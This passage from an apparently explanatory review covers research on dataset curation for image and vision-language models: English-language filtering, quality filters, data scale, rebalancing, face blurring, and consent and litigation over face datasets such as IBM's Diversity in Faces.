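| Worldwide for five-sixths of training, then English | 45.91% | 70.33% |
| English for five-sixths of training, then worldwide | 46.24% | 68.45% |
| Worldwide only, translated | 49.46% | 68.23% |

When worldwide data made up one sixth of the mix, the model gained 2.6 points on landmarks and lost less than a tenth of a point on ImageNet, which is well within the variation between runs. With an equal mix, it gained 4.5 points on landmarks and lost 0.7 on ImageNet. As in the budget example with majority and minority images, the first step away from the usual mix sacrifices little accuracy, and later steps sacrifice more.

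The order of the training data matters because the final stage of training has a disproportionate effect. A model that trained mostly on worldwide data and finished on English data lost much of its advantage on landmarks, though it stayed about two points ahead of the English-only model and matched its ImageNet score. The reverse order gave a worse tradeoff. Finishing an English-only model on worldwide data improved its landmark score about as much as the five-to-one mix did, but lowered its ImageNet score by almost two points.

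Mixing is the better choice for someone starting from scratch. Fine-tuning takes far less computation for someone who already has a model trained on worldwide data, since 50,000 steps were often enough and training a new model takes more than 12 times as many. Teams that have an English-only model have the worst options, because they must either accept the loss on ImageNet or train a new model.

Pouget and colleagues conclude that builders should stop training on English-filtered data. Their results support this for any model with users worldwide. The case is weaker for a product with only English-speaking users in Western countries, but the five-to-one mix has such a small downside that the English filter is hard to justify even there.

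### When varied data also raises ImageNet scores

Nguyen and colleagues found no such conflict. They used DataComp, a benchmark in which researchers filter the same pool of web data and train the same kind of model on what they keep. They translated the captions of 128 million image-caption pairs into English before applying the quality filter, so that a good Turkish or Japanese caption could score as well as an English one. They picked the best cut-off for each approach and trained every model for the same number of steps.

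| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Original captions, filtered | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| Filtered, then translated | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Translated, then filtered | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| Original and translated sets combined | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

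Translating captions before filtering improved every score in the table, but translating them afterwards made the scores worse, probably because machine translation garbles captions that are already barely grammatical. The benefit therefore came from the choice of pictures. The sets filtered using original and translated captions shared only about two-thirds of their pictures, and most pictures in the translated set had captions that were not originally in English.

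When the team trained the models ten times longer, the combined set beat the filtered original captions by 4.2 points on ImageNet. In a separate comparison on GeoDE, using the best-scoring 30% of pairs in each case, translating captions before filtering raised accuracy in all six regions, and by 5.5 points in Africa. Few of the captions were in African languages, so the model must have learned something from other parts of the world that helped it with African pictures.

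Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether pictures with English captions differ from the rest. A simple classifier distinguished the two kinds with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds therefore overlap heavily, but each contains things the other lacks. Stoves are one example, which is consistent with the curator's complaint about the clean, new stoves in ImageNet.

Neither team explains why the Google models lost accuracy on ImageNet while the DataComp models gained it, but the scale of the data is a likely reason. The DataComp pool was small enough for good pictures to be scarce. The English-only model was trained on each of its 16 million pairs about eight times, and the model with 25.6 million pairs was trained on each about five times, so the second model's advantage may come partly from having more pictures. Google had far more English pairs, and adding foreign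 ones mainly took up training time.

Another reason may be that Google's main comparison used little quality filtering, so the worldwide set probably contained many bad captions. Pouget and colleagues repeated the test in a shorter run, after using a filter trained on worldwide data to discard about 60% of the image-caption pairs. The model trained on worldwide data with translated captions still did better on Dollar Street and landmarks, and it scored only 0.6 points lower on ImageNet. They did only one run per dataset, so the exact figure is uncertain.

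### Whom a quality filter removes

Quality filters can also change which people appear in a dataset. *Who's in and who's out* (Hong, Agnew et al., 2024) audited the standard CLIP filter on DataComp's pool of image-caption pairs. It used the images, captions and source websites to infer which groups the pairs related to, then compared how often the filter discarded each group's pairs.

The filter discarded pairs relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. Some of these groups were already scarce in the unfiltered pool, and the filter made them scarcer, which Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification. For example, if a group appears in 2% of the pairs, and the filter keeps 30% of all pairs but only 20% of that group's, the group's share falls to 1.3%.

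Hong and colleagues inferred the groups, and software that guesses someone's identity from a caption or a face can be wrong more often for some people than for others. The audit also counts pairs without training new models, so it shows who is removed from the data but not how much less accurate models become for them. Automatically removing near-duplicate pictures to save computing costs deserves the same scrutiny, since Slyman (2024) warns in *FairDeDup* that it can also change the balance of a dataset.

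Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on filtered data. They made three sets of 5 billion pairs: a plain sample of English pairs, English pairs chosen by CLIP, and pairs chosen by a second filter they trained on raw web data. The table gives each model's error rates after training on 30 billion examples, so lower is better.

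| Error | Unfiltered English | CLIP filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| Landmarks | 44.2% | 46.4% | 70.2% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
| Dollar Street, locating the photograph | 72.5% | 82.8% | 87.8% |

CLIP's filter lowered the ImageNet error by 0.4 points and raised the error in locating photographs by 10 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that quality filters reduce cultural diversity. This is true on average, but not every filter harms every group. The second filter gave the best results for naming objects on Dollar Street, though its results for landmarks were very poor.

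The benefits of CLIP's filter shrink as training gets longer, while the harm grows. After 1 billion examples, the CLIP-filtered model was 3.5 points ahead on ImageNet and also ahead on landmarks. After 30 billion, its lead on ImageNet had almost disappeared and it was behind on landmarks. Its extra error in locating Dollar Street photographs had also risen from 4 points to 10. Good captions seem to help a model learn quickly, and varied pictures seem to help it keep improving. Strict filtering is therefore easier to justify for university researchers with little computing power than for large companies.

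In one test, contrary to the general pattern, the CLIP-filtered model was less skewed towards men than the model trained on unfiltered English data. When the only available labels for random ImageNet pictures were "Male" and "Female", the filtered model labelled 64% of them "Male", compared with 81% for the unfiltered model. A filter can therefore reduce this skew even while it reduces a model's knowledge of the wider world.

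### Collecting a hundred billion pairs

If filters throw away too much, another approach is to filter very little and collect more. Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion pairs from the web, about ten times as many as the largest earlier datasets. They removed harmful images and personal information but applied no language or quality filter. For comparison, they drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Every model saw 100 billion examples, so a model trained on the 10-billion set saw each pair about ten times. These are the results for the largest of three model sizes:

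| | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet error | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Landmark error | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Dollar Street error, naming the object | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Dollar Street error, locating the photograph | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Dollar Street income gap | 32.2 points | 33.0 points | 32.1 points |

Increasing the dataset from 10 to 100 billion pairs did not significantly change results across the Western benchmarks as a group. It did significantly improve results across the tests of cultural diversity, mostly in identifying where photographs were taken. Naming household objects correctly matters more to the people who own them, but the error rate on that task fell by only 1.2 points.

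Wang and colleagues also report that the extra data reduced differences between groups. On GeoDE, the gap between world regions did narrow for all three model sizes. The evidence on income is much weaker. The largest model's accuracy rose by 0.2 points for the poorest households and fell by 0.7 for the richest, so the small reduction in the gap came mostly from the richest households' loss. For the middle-sized model, the gap grew slightly.

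Gender associations did not improve either. The largest model preferred "Male" to "Female" for 85.0% of random pictures when trained on 10 billion pairs and for 86.6% when trained on 100 billion. It also continued to associate men and women with different occupations in choices such as "secretary" or "manager". This is to be expected, because the smaller datasets were random samples of the larger one. A larger sample has more examples of rare things, but if managers are associated with men on the web, they will be in the larger sample too.

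Wang and colleagues chose to raise the share of seven languages that are rare online: Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu. Together these made up 0.8% of the data. The team repeated examples until each language reached 1%, and filled the remaining 93% with the original mix. They then measured how often models failed to match pictures with captions.

| Error of the middle-sized model | Original mix | Rebalanced |
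|---|---|---|
| Rare languages, 10 billion pairs | 77.1% | 72.0% |
| Rare languages, 100 billion pairs | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| Common languages, 100 billion pairs | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 billion pairs | 28.5% | 28.8% |

For rare languages, rebalancing 10 billion pairs worked better than collecting 100 billion without rebalancing. Rebalancing lowered scores on both common languages and ImageNet by about 0.8 points with 10 billion pairs and about 0.3 points with 100 billion. Builders who cannot afford Google's collection can therefore still improve results for rare languages, but repeating the same examples helps only to a point. Maori appears on only about 0.001% of the pages, and after rebalancing the model still failed to find the right picture for 96% of Maori captions. Rebalancing also did not reduce the error on Dollar Street, so a method that helps speakers of rare languages does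 not necessarily help poor households.

### Whether translated data can replace local data

Translating captions is much easier than finding new pictures, so builders may prefer to translate a large English dataset for each market. *WAON* (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach for Japan by fine-tuning SigLIP 2, a model already trained on worldwide data, on different sets of Japanese captions. The team assembled 1,870 pictures of 374 things connected with Japan, such as the Shiba Inu and Tokyo Tower, to evaluate the resulting models.

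Before fine-tuning, the model recognised 87.8% of the pictures. Fine-tuning on 155 million pairs from Japanese web pages raised this to 95.1%. Fine-tuning instead on a collection of 1.45 billion pairs from English pages, with the captions translated into Japanese, lowered it to 76.8%. On ImageNet with Japanese category names, the translated data gave the larger gain.

The datasets also differed in size and filtering, so Sugiura and colleagues reduced each to 10 million pairs and applied the same filter to all of them. Japanese pages still gave 91.6% and translated English pages 85.7%. The same ranking held when they fine-tuned OpenAI's original CLIP. This may be because the typical test item appeared in 608 captions in the Japanese set and 67 in the translated set.

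This is compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that translation helped, because the pictures came from different places. Nguyen and colleagues translated foreign captions into English, which let more foreign pictures through the filter. The translated Japanese dataset still had the pictures that English speakers had put online, with translated captions.

The experiment also shows that local data can improve a model trained on worldwide data, though Japan is an easy case because Japanese is the second most common language in Wang and colleagues' collection, at almost 9% of pages. Nobody could scrape 155 million captions in Maori, so for communities with little presence on the web, builders would have to make new pictures or ask people for them.

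People who want a ready-made model no longer have to choose one trained only on English data. Sugiura and colleagues point to SigLIP 2 and Meta CLIP 2, both from 2025, as strong, freely downloadable models trained on worldwide data.

### Models that produce text and images

Most of these experiments used models that match images with text. There is less evidence about models that write answers about images or generate new ones, as many current systems do. Wang and colleagues built the image-processing part of their middle-sized models into PaliGemma, a Google model that generates text. Average scores on a wide range of tasks were 75.1 with 1 billion image-text pairs, 73.7 with 10 billion and 75.3 with 100 billion, so they did not improve consistently with more data. But many of the tasks, such as reading charts and documents, have little to do with geography, so a benefit for people in particular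 places could easily have gone unnoticed.

Image generators have trouble with less familiar cultures. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested generators on 300 foods, garments, buildings and other cultural items, and asked people who identify with each culture to judge the results. One item was banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. A generator drew a bank when given only the name, and a man when given the name and the country. When the prompt also said that banku was a dumpling, the generator drew one, but a Ghanaian judge found it generic.

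Filters may have contributed to such failures by removing images of Ghanaian food from the training data, or there may have been very few such images online. Rege and colleagues tested finished systems, so they could not distinguish between these explanations. Distinguishing them would take an experiment like Google's, with two image generators that differ only in how their training data was filtered.

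### The people in the scraped pictures

Removing a filter makes a dataset more representative by using more people's pictures without asking them. This makes the dataset's composition fairer, but not the process of collecting it. People who never agreed to appear in a dataset may be happy for a filter to discard their photographs, even if models then work less well for people like them.

Outsiders also have little chance to inspect the largest collections. Google has not released its 100 billion pairs, citing industry policy on proprietary data, so people cannot check whether they are in it. Sugiura and colleagues published the web addresses of their 155 million images and promise to remove problematic entries on request. This is more open but makes the dataset less stable. In June 2025, when they tried to download an older Japanese collection of 120 million pairs, broken links had reduced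 it to 85 million.

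## Experiments on balancing, removing and blurring images of people

Dataset builders can also change a collection after scraping and filtering it. They can delete offensive labels and the pictures filed under them, blur faces, or drop pictures until each group appears equally often. On ImageNet, deleting labels doesn't change the usual benchmark score, and blurring lowers it by less than a point on average. Balancing can lower accuracy a lot, and models often keep the bias it was meant to remove because they can infer gender or race from other things in the picture.

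### Removing ImageNet's offensive labels

The full ImageNet has 2,832 categories of people. Their names come from WordNet, which includes slurs. ImageNet's builders dropped the entries that WordNet described as offensive or derogatory, but they missed many others. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen drew public attention to these labels in 2019. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane later audited ImageNet and another large collection, Tiny Images. Birhane (2021) says in *Automating Ambiguity* that the audit led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images.

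In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) describe a repair of ImageNet that began in 2018 and involved two of its original builders. Twelve graduate students judged whether each label was safe. They flagged insults, labels that could offend when applied to the wrong person, such as religions and sexual orientations, and any label they were unsure about.

Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Hobbyist" scored 1.2 and "skier" 4.5. The team recommends against training models on categories that average below 4.

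| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Left after removing unsafe labels | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Left after removing labels that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The second test matters because a search engine returns pictures for almost any word. Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that someone is Bahamian, but a search for the word brings up people in traditional Bahamian costume, and a model trained on those pictures learns to recognize the costume. The ratings are imperfect. Workers gave "daughter" a 5, perhaps because they pictured their own daughters, but a photograph rarely shows whose daughter someone is.

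Accuracy scores are a poor guide to which categories are bad. Yang, Qinami and colleagues trained a model on 143 of the safe categories, and it classified 63.8% of images correctly in the easily pictured categories and 53.0% in the others. But it reached 89% on "Ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times), which workers had found hard to picture. Many of the images in that category showed old artefacts, which are easy to tell apart from people.

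The repair has no effect on the standard ImageNet score, because only three of the 1,000 competition categories show people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player) and all three passed both tests. But anyone who trains on the full collection loses almost 90% of the images in its person categories.

The remaining categories still show some groups much more than others. In a sample of 13,900 images from 139 categories, women appeared less often than men, and on average only 6.2% of a category's images showed someone with dark skin. The exceptions, such as rappers (66.4%) and basketball players (34.5%), mostly followed stereotypes.

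To correct this, the team proposed a web tool that removes images of over-represented groups until a category has the mix the user wants. Suppose a category has 80 images of men and 20 of women, and the user wants equal numbers. The tool holds back a tenth of the smaller group, so that users cannot easily infer the labels of the people it removed, and returns 18 images of each, which means the user loses 64 of the 100. Balancing gender and skin colour together would leave too few images, so the tool handles one attribute at a time.

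The team chose not to publish the labels for individual images, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress that person, so outside researchers can't use the labels to measure a model's accuracy for each group. It also did not test how rebalancing affects a model's accuracy.

### Blurring faces

Deleting person categories does not remove people who appear in pictures of other things. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) found 562,626 faces in 17% of the images in the competition version. They located the faces with Amazon's detection software and had crowd workers correct the results. Relying on software alone could have given some groups less privacy, because face software tends to work less well on them.

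They then trained 15 models on the original images, on images with blurred faces and on images with grey boxes over the faces, and tested each model on images treated the same way as its training images. Blurring lowered top-1 accuracy by an average of 0.7 points and top-5 accuracy by 0.4. The grey boxes, which remove more information, lowered top-1 accuracy by 0.9 points and top-5 accuracy by 0.7.

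Losses were much larger than average for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels.

Some other large changes meant very little. Top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most of those pictures contain no human face. The two breeds look so similar that a model's choice between them is close to arbitrary, and blurring happened to shift that choice toward huskies. Top-5 accuracy for both breeds barely changed.

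Researchers often train a model on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task for which they have fewer images. Yang, Yau and colleagues tried four such tasks. Models first trained on blurred images did about as well as those first trained on unblurred images at recognising objects, recognising scenes and locating objects, and they were no worse even at locating people.

Results were erratic on the fourth task, which was to identify features of faces such as a smile or glasses. Two small models lost 4.8 and 3.1 points with blurring, while six others did as well or better. One of the six gained 8 points, which is more likely a quirk of training than a benefit of blurring.

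All of these models were classifiers or object detectors, and most had designs that are now old. The result does not cover every current use, since an image generator trained on blurred faces would presumably learn to draw blurred faces. Blurring also protects people only weakly. Yang, Yau and colleagues warn that people may still be recognisable by their height or clothing. Blurring faces also makes a dataset harder to audit, since annotators judge age and skin tone partly from faces.

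### Why equal numbers of men and women are not enough

A model trained on images in which women mostly appear in kitchens may predict too often that a woman is cooking. An obvious remedy is to train it on equal numbers of images of men and women cooking. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach on COCO, where models identify objects, and imSitu, where they identify activities.

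The experiments measured bias with a second model, called an attacker, which guesses whether a picture shows a man or a woman. The attacker doesn't see the picture, only a list of objects or the activity. It guessed right 67.7% of the time from COCO's correct labels, because some objects appear more often with one gender, and 70.5% of the time from the outputs of a model trained on COCO.

Since the model also makes mistakes, which should hide some of this information, the fair comparison is with labels that contain as many random errors as the model's outputs do:

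bias amplification = attacker's accuracy on the model's outputs − attacker's accuracy on equally inaccurate labels

For COCO, this is 70.5% − 60.5%, or about 10 percentage points. The team then removed images until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women. In the table, F1 measures how well the model does its main task.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
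|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Attacker's accuracy on correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Attacker's accuracy on model's outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Bias amplification | 9.9 points | 10.4 points | 20.5 points | 21.6 points |
| F1 | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the models' outputs still contained information about it. Balancing lowered the attacker's accuracy on the outputs by 7 points for COCO and 2 for imSitu, but it did not reduce bias amplification.

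Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models rely on things nobody labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. The model learns to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will predict "cooking" too often for women. A dataset builder could also balance how often children appear with men and women, but only after labelling the children, and other unlabelled features would always remain.

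The 11-point drop in F1 for COCO is larger than the effect of balance alone. The team balanced the data by removing 73% of the images, and a model trained on so few would do worse even without balancing. Collecting more pictures of women instead would avoid most of that loss.

The team had more success with changing the model. They penalised it during training whenever another network could guess gender from its internal representation. This cut bias amplification to 4.6 points on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu, and lowered F1 by only 1.2 and 2.3 respectively. Blacking out faces cut amplification on COCO only from 9.9 to 9.3 points. Although hiding a face may protect someone's identity, it leaves most of the clues to gender in the image.

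Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) looked for those clues in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*. They trained models to predict the gender label of people in COCO pictures while hiding more and more of each picture. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher "woman" score to a random picture of a woman than to a random picture of a man, which is 50% for random guessing.

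| What the model could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle hiding the person | 70.8% |
| The size and position of that rectangle | 58.0% |
| The picture's average colour | 58.0% |

Colour probably helps distinguish images of men from images of women because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women are in close-ups. Skateboards and ties were associated with men, and handbags and hair dryers with women. The results were similar when the team used equal numbers of men and women.

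These findings cast doubt on attempts to erase gender from pictures. When Meister and colleagues ran a version of the penalty method that deletes pixels, 76.8% of the deleted pixels were in the background. They argue that this destroys information a model needs for its real task. The harm was small on COCO, where the pixel-deleting version in the earlier study lost less than one point of F1. But COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, and a system that has to describe a whole scene could lose more.

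Meister and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy separately for each group and using models that take group differences into account. They also point out that a gender cue is not necessarily harmful. A model that could detect more grass behind men would not harm anyone unless it also made more mistakes about women or repeated a stereotype.

### Racially balanced face data

Face recognition datasets also often aim to include equal numbers of people from each racial group. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tested whether this balance gives the most equal results across groups. They built 89 training sets, each with 18 pictures of each of 5,000 people, and varied only the mix of four racial categories. The trained models then decided whether two photographs showed the same person, so guessing would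 be right 50% of the time. The table shows five of the mixes for one type of model, ArcFace.

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 9.0 points |
| 30% African, rest equal | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 7.6 points |
| 60% African, rest equal | 76.0% | 72.1% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 76.1% | 8.7 points |
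| Half African, half Caucasian | 76.4% | 72.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 10.8 points |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 1.9 points |

Gwilliam and colleagues highlight the 30% mix, which had the same average accuracy as equal shares and a smaller spread between groups. But much of the difference in spread may be chance. Replacing about 84 of the African people in that mix with Indian people should hardly matter, yet it raised the variance of the four groups' accuracies from 8.2 to 12.2, not far below the 13.5 for equal shares.

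The 60% mix is better evidence because it was at least as accurate as equal shares for every group, and more than four points more accurate for African faces.

The strangest result came from the half-and-half mix, which contained no Asian or Indian faces yet gave better results for both groups than equal shares did. In a separate test, a model trained only on Asian faces correctly judged 71.8% of Asian pairs, while one trained only on Caucasian faces correctly judged 76.4% of them.

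The pictures themselves may explain this result. Asian and Indian faces fill more of the frame in the training data than in the test photographs, so those pictures may have been less useful for training. The study therefore shows that equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy, but copying its best mix would be a mistake, because the best mix could be quite different with other photographs.

The team also found that, in all but one case, adding pictures of people already in a dataset raised accuracy more than adding the same number of pictures of new people. This could help dataset builders who ask people for permission, because going back to someone who has already agreed is probably easier than recruiting a stranger.

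### Balancing image-text data

Balancing is harder for vision-language models, because users can ask them about anything and no builder can list every label in advance. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP models on 1 billion image-text pairs each. They separate two problems:

- Representation bias is the difference between a group's share of the data and its target share. If the target is 50% men and the data has 80%, the bias is 30 points.
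- Association bias is the difference in how often a label occurs with one group and with everyone else. If 6% of the pictures of men and 2% of the others show pilots, the bias is 4 points.

A dataset can have equal numbers of men and women and still show nearly all its pilots as men. The team's algorithm removed about 10% of the data to even out the numbers and break the link between gender and occupation. In some runs it also broke the link between gender and related items, such as computers and briefcases. As in the cooking example, a model may associate cockpits with machines, and machines with men, even if half the pilots in the data are women.

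Balancing reduced both kinds of bias in the models. Including the related items further reduced the models' tendency to choose "man" over "woman" for pictures that gave no reason for either. But it left the models with stronger links between gender and occupation than simpler balancing did, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

The timing of balanced data also affected the two biases differently. The preference for "man" depended mostly on the last data used in training, even when that data made up only the final tenth. Links between gender and occupation changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether early or late. A developer can therefore correct the first bias in a finished model with little retraining, but correcting the second takes much more.

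Balancing tended to improve classification and to worsen the matching of pictures with captions, because it changed the proportion of pictures that show people. With SigLIP and a quality filter, both improved slightly. ImageNet accuracy rose from 77% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO pictures for which the right caption was among the model's top five rose from 86% to 87%. Balancing reduced performance much more in the earlier COCO experiment because that dataset was small and balancing removed most of it.

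Adding more data was not a substitute for balancing. Training on more pairs barely changed the preference for "man", and longer training on unbalanced data strengthened the links between gender and occupation. In the 2025 Google study of 100 billion pairs, a larger collection also did not reduce the preference for "Male", which is good evidence that size alone does not solve the problem in more recent models. In 2025 experiments by Alloula and colleagues, balancing two large radiology models by gender or race had little effect, which supports the broader point that equal numbers do not guarantee an improvement.

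### Levelling down

Developers can also leave the data unchanged and penalise a model during training for treating groups differently. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* found that this often makes image classifiers worse for everyone. In tests on CelebA, a dataset of faces, a stronger penalty narrowed the difference between men and women in the share of positive cases the model found. But accuracy fell for both groups, including the one the model had already served worse.

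The paper's explanation is that large image models can fit their training images almost perfectly. If a model makes no errors on those images, its error rates there are already equal, and a rule that demands equal errors has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images. In the earlier division of error into noise, bias and variance, the first two are close to zero, which leaves:

accuracy gap ≈ |variance for group A − variance for group B|

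The penalty can still shrink the gap by disrupting training. This pushes the model towards guessing, which makes it look fairer, as with the drowsiness detectors. Researchers usually report average accuracy and a fairness score, so readers who see accuracy fall and the fairness score improve may assume that the worse-off group gained.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the problem to the goal itself, because most group fairness measures require equality without specifying the level at which groups should be equal. The most accurate model that satisfies such a measure is often one that performs worse for the better-served group. The paper gives two exceptions: when the search for the best model fails, and when the model is too simple to treat groups differently. The second fits the finding that methods designed for simple models work badly on large image classifiers.

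*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* recommends judging models by worst-group accuracy instead. In the face recognition results, the mix of 25% African and 75% Asian faces had by far the smallest accuracy gap, 1.9 points, but it was less accurate than equal shares for all four groups. Its worst-group accuracy, 70.2%, was the lowest of the five mixes in the table. The half African, half Caucasian mix had the highest, 72.9%, although it also had the largest gap.

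This measure can also mislead, because a model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score if a developer looks only at the share of positive cases found in the worst-served group. The paper's criticism is limited to fairness measures that compare accuracy, so it does not apply to demographic parity.

If variance causes the gap, the group with lower accuracy needs more images, and more varied ones. Because *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* worked with a fixed dataset, it used an image generator to make extra faces for whichever group had the lowest accuracy on images held back from training. Of all the methods tested, only this one raised accuracy for the disadvantaged groups. It reduces the need for new photographs, but the generator must still be trained on pictures of real people.

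## Datasets collected with consent and payment

A few teams have asked people for pictures and paid them, instead of balancing, blurring or deleting images already scraped from the web. The resulting datasets are good at revealing accuracy gaps, but they are small and still leave some people out. At current prices, they could not replace the billions of scraped images used to train large models.

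### Being seen and being mis-seen

Fairness auditors rely on face datasets labelled with ancestry, age and gender, but these labels can also be misused. They are just as useful to someone building software that sorts people by race.

*Being “Seen” Versus “Mis-Seen”* (Xiang, 2022) describes a conflict between two reasonable wishes that most people have, to avoid being "seen" and to avoid being "mis-seen". People are "seen" when their images are in the data used to develop a model. They are "mis-seen" when the finished system works badly for them, for instance by failing to detect their face or confusing them with someone else. Cameras can still record people whose images are not in the data. In 2019 US police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, because of a faulty face recognition match. Parks spent ten days in jail and paid close to $5,000 for his legal defence before the case was dismissed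 for lack of evidence.

Xiang accepts that a ban can resolve the conflict for police face recognition. A ban is a poor answer for the software that helps a car detect pedestrians or a camera focus on a face, because few people want those systems banned and the systems need to work for everyone.

Dataset builders can avoid asking people for personal details by guessing them. For FairFace, a dataset of faces balanced by race, crowd workers guessed each person's race, gender and age. A label was accepted if at least two workers agreed, and the image was discarded if no two agreed. Xiang points out that this could remove people who do not fit neatly into the categories, such as multiracial or transgender people, from a dataset meant to improve representation.

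Governments can also use pictures of people who had little say in whether their pictures were used. NIST tests face recognition on police mugshots, visa photographs and pictures of people crossing the border. To test how well the software works on children, it has used images of exploited children, partly because privacy rules make other pictures of children hard to get.

### Diversity in Faces

The conflict can end up in court, as it did with IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset. IBM released the dataset in January 2019 to help researchers find and reduce bias in face recognition, and it was far more balanced than earlier collections. The pictures came from Flickr, under licences that allowed reuse. IBM had no record of anyone's race, so it computed substitute measures from the pictures, including skin colour and facial proportions.

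Journalists soon reported that the people in the pictures had never agreed to this. The licences covered copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, and did not show that the people pictured had consented. In 2020, Illinois residents who appeared in the dataset sued IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the face recognition company FaceFirst under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, as Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* recounts.

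IBM argued that the law excludes photographs. The judge was not persuaded and let most of the case continue, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. The parties later agreed to end the cases against IBM and FaceFirst.

Microsoft and Amazon won in October 2022 because there was too little evidence connecting their use of the dataset to Illinois. According to the law firm Willkie (2022), both companies had downloaded the pictures to test whether they would make their products work for more kinds of people, and neither adopted them. Google also won on similar grounds in March 2024 but has since settled, according to CADE's *Google settles biometric privacy lawsuit over facial recognition dataset*.

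The cases ended by agreement or depended on where the companies had used the data, so none of them resolved whether the aim of reducing bias can excuse a lack of consent. They were still expensive enough to serve as a warning. IBM withdrew the dataset and later left the face recognition business, which Xiang attributes partly to the controversy.

Other datasets of Flickr pictures, including COCO, stayed online without lawsuits. One likely reason is that IBM had measured people's faces, and the Illinois law concerns biometric data. If so, the measurements that made IBM's dataset useful for studying bias also exposed the company to a lawsuit. A company that never checked its models for bias would have avoided this risk. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) describes a kind of "ethics nihilism" among some developers, who do not test for bias at all because they have no responsible way to do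 it.

### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Withdrawing a dataset does little for the people in it if others have already copied it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology took down Tiny Images in 2020, after an audit by Prabhu and Birhane. It held about 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels square, filed under WordNet nouns that included slurs. Its makers said they could not clean the collection by hand because the pictures were too small for people to inspect reliably. Two labelled subsets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, are still standard material for teaching and for testing new methods.

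*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of people. Two of them, MS-Celeb-1M (10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people) and DukeMTMC (surveillance video from a university campus), had been withdrawn in 2019. Researchers kept using both, often through copies or derived datasets. The withdrawal notices left it unclear whether people who already had the data could continue to use it.

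Peng and colleagues conclude that a dataset's makers should look after it for as long as it is in use. This is hard with scraped data, because the makers usually have no way to contact the people shown and often do not know who has downloaded the pictures.

Andrews and colleagues (2023) turned such lessons into advice for people planning a new dataset, in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*. Their recommendations cover three subjects:

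- Purpose: builders should write down what the dataset is for before they collect anything, so that they cannot invent a justification afterwards.
- Consent and privacy: everyone identifiable in a picture should agree to its use and be able to change their mind, and builders should conceal bystanders.
- Diversity: people should describe themselves instead of having annotators guess, and builders should also record things like lighting and camera type, which can affect accuracy.

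The advice applies to datasets used to evaluate models. This keeps it realistic, but it leaves out the much larger training datasets, which contain most people's pictures.

### Why consented pictures are scarce

Social media companies are in the best position to ask for consent, because their users upload pictures for free. But users also upload pictures of their friends. Xiang notes that a platform may have to identify a friend with face recognition before it can tell whether the friend has agreed.

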